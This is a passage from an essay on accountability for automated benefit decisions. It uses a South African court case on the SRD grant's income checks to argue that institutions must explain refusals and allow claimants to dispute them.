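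The trigger is the most useful of these for the benefits office, if somebody can define "material". One way would be to run last year's 30,000 files through the old and new versions, and treat the new version as a new rule if more than, say, 300 decisions change. Routine retraining might well exceed that threshold, which is a reason to have the trigger.

Deferring to audits is attractive because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, so oversight doesn't have to grow as fast as the caseload. But an audit lapses when the model changes, so the office would depend on its provider to report every update. An audit might also approve the model that wrongly refers 60 people. Courts could reasonably defer to a good audit on whether the model is accurate enough or treats women and men alike, but they shouldn't defer to it on whether the model misread one claimant's wages.

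### A grant refused by simple arithmetic

A dispute over a South African welfare grant shows that an institution can fail people badly even when anyone could retrace its method. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some 8 million people. Applicants' income must be no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this automatically. It looks for their names in government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and has banks report whether too much money came into their accounts that month.

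The bank check only adds up the money coming into an account. Suppose an applicant's sister sends her R700 to pay for a relative's funeral. This puts the total over R624, so SASSA refuses the grant. Anyone with her bank statement could retrace the decision in a minute and see that the R700 caused the refusal.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria nevertheless held that both checks were unlawful. Everyone in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable because they contained outdated entries. The bank check counted every deposit as income, even money the applicant was holding for someone else. When the two checks disagreed, the bank check's result prevailed. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal, and the online form had no place for extra information. An applicant might therefore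 know exactly which deposit had led to her refusal but have no way to explain it.

The judge also concluded that the government was using the checks to keep down the number of recipients. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Those rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks can't account for the whole fall.

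The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the challengers' figures that the databases wrongly exclude people 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals fail. Only one side gave these figures, but appeals that can't hear new evidence would probably fail nearly always. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

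Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) treats the case as a warning about AI and describes applicants as subject to "algorithmic whims". The warning about automation is fair, but the bank check wasn't arbitrary in that way, because it did the same sum for everybody. The old databases, the crude definition of income and the closed appeal would have done the same damage if clerks had done the calculations by hand. The judge could order remedies without asking how any model worked. Among other things, the order limits "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, allows new evidence on appeal, and lets people apply in person.

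If SASSA had instead used a model with 300 inputs, even an applicant with an open appeal wouldn't have known which deposit to explain, or whether a deposit was the problem. The benefits office therefore owes its claimant both a way to find out what counted against her and a hearing where she can dispute it. If the office blames a wrongful referral on the model's complexity, a court should ask whether anyone would have listened to her had she known the reason.

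The judgment also supports Kroll and Pamuk on what an institution must say about its system. It quotes an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that when a government's social policy is challenged, the government must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and why it chose the policy. The government failed this test on something as simple as the size of the grant. It had insisted that any increase was unaffordable, then raised the grant by R20 without explaining where the money came from or why it chose that amount.

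### Who answers when several parties hold part of the account

The South African government also struggled to settle who should explain the decisions. May (2026), in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, reports that the Department of Social Development and SASSA contract commercial banks to verify applicants' incomes and pay out grants. The banks could see the deposits, SASSA made the decisions, the minister of social development wrote the regulations, and the Treasury controlled the budget. In court, the department and SASSA left much of the defence to the Treasury. The judge said they had "totally abdicated their responsibilities", and held that the finance minister's say over the money did not let the minister dictate the rules.

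The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty long before machine learning was common. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites her warning that it is hard to say who is accountable for a computer system because "many hands" build and run it, and that people then find it easy to blame the computer.

The provider knows how the model works. The benefits office has the claimant's records and chose the threshold, and the official who signed the letter knows what she looked at before signing. When the claimant asks why she was referred, each can truthfully reply that someone else has the missing part of the answer.

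The office should have to answer to the claimant for the whole decision. It picked the provider, set the threshold and sent the letter, and she has no contract that lets her demand anything from the provider. The provider should answer to the office under their contract, and to regulators where the law requires it. If the provider's refusal to explain a score leads a court to annul referrals, the office can try to recover the cost from the provider, but that dispute does not concern the claimant.

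The official should answer for what she could have done, such as opening the tax record and noticing that the employer had filed late. Blaming her for a score she could not test would be unfair. Her managers are at fault if they gave her four minutes per file and showed her only the score.

Caputo distinguishes understanding a decision from identifying who is responsible for it. The office can always identify who is responsible, even for a referral it can't retrace, by naming in the letter a senior official who must respond to complaints. This takes almost no effort, and it prevents the office from using the provider's failure to explain a referral as an excuse for not answering.

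The South African judge made the minister of social development, SASSA and the finance minister "jointly and severally" liable for the challengers' legal costs. The challengers could therefore collect the full amount from any one of them and leave the three to settle their shares among themselves. A similar rule would suit explanations, so that the claimant could demand the full explanation from the office, and the office would be held responsible for any part that the provider or the official failed to supply.
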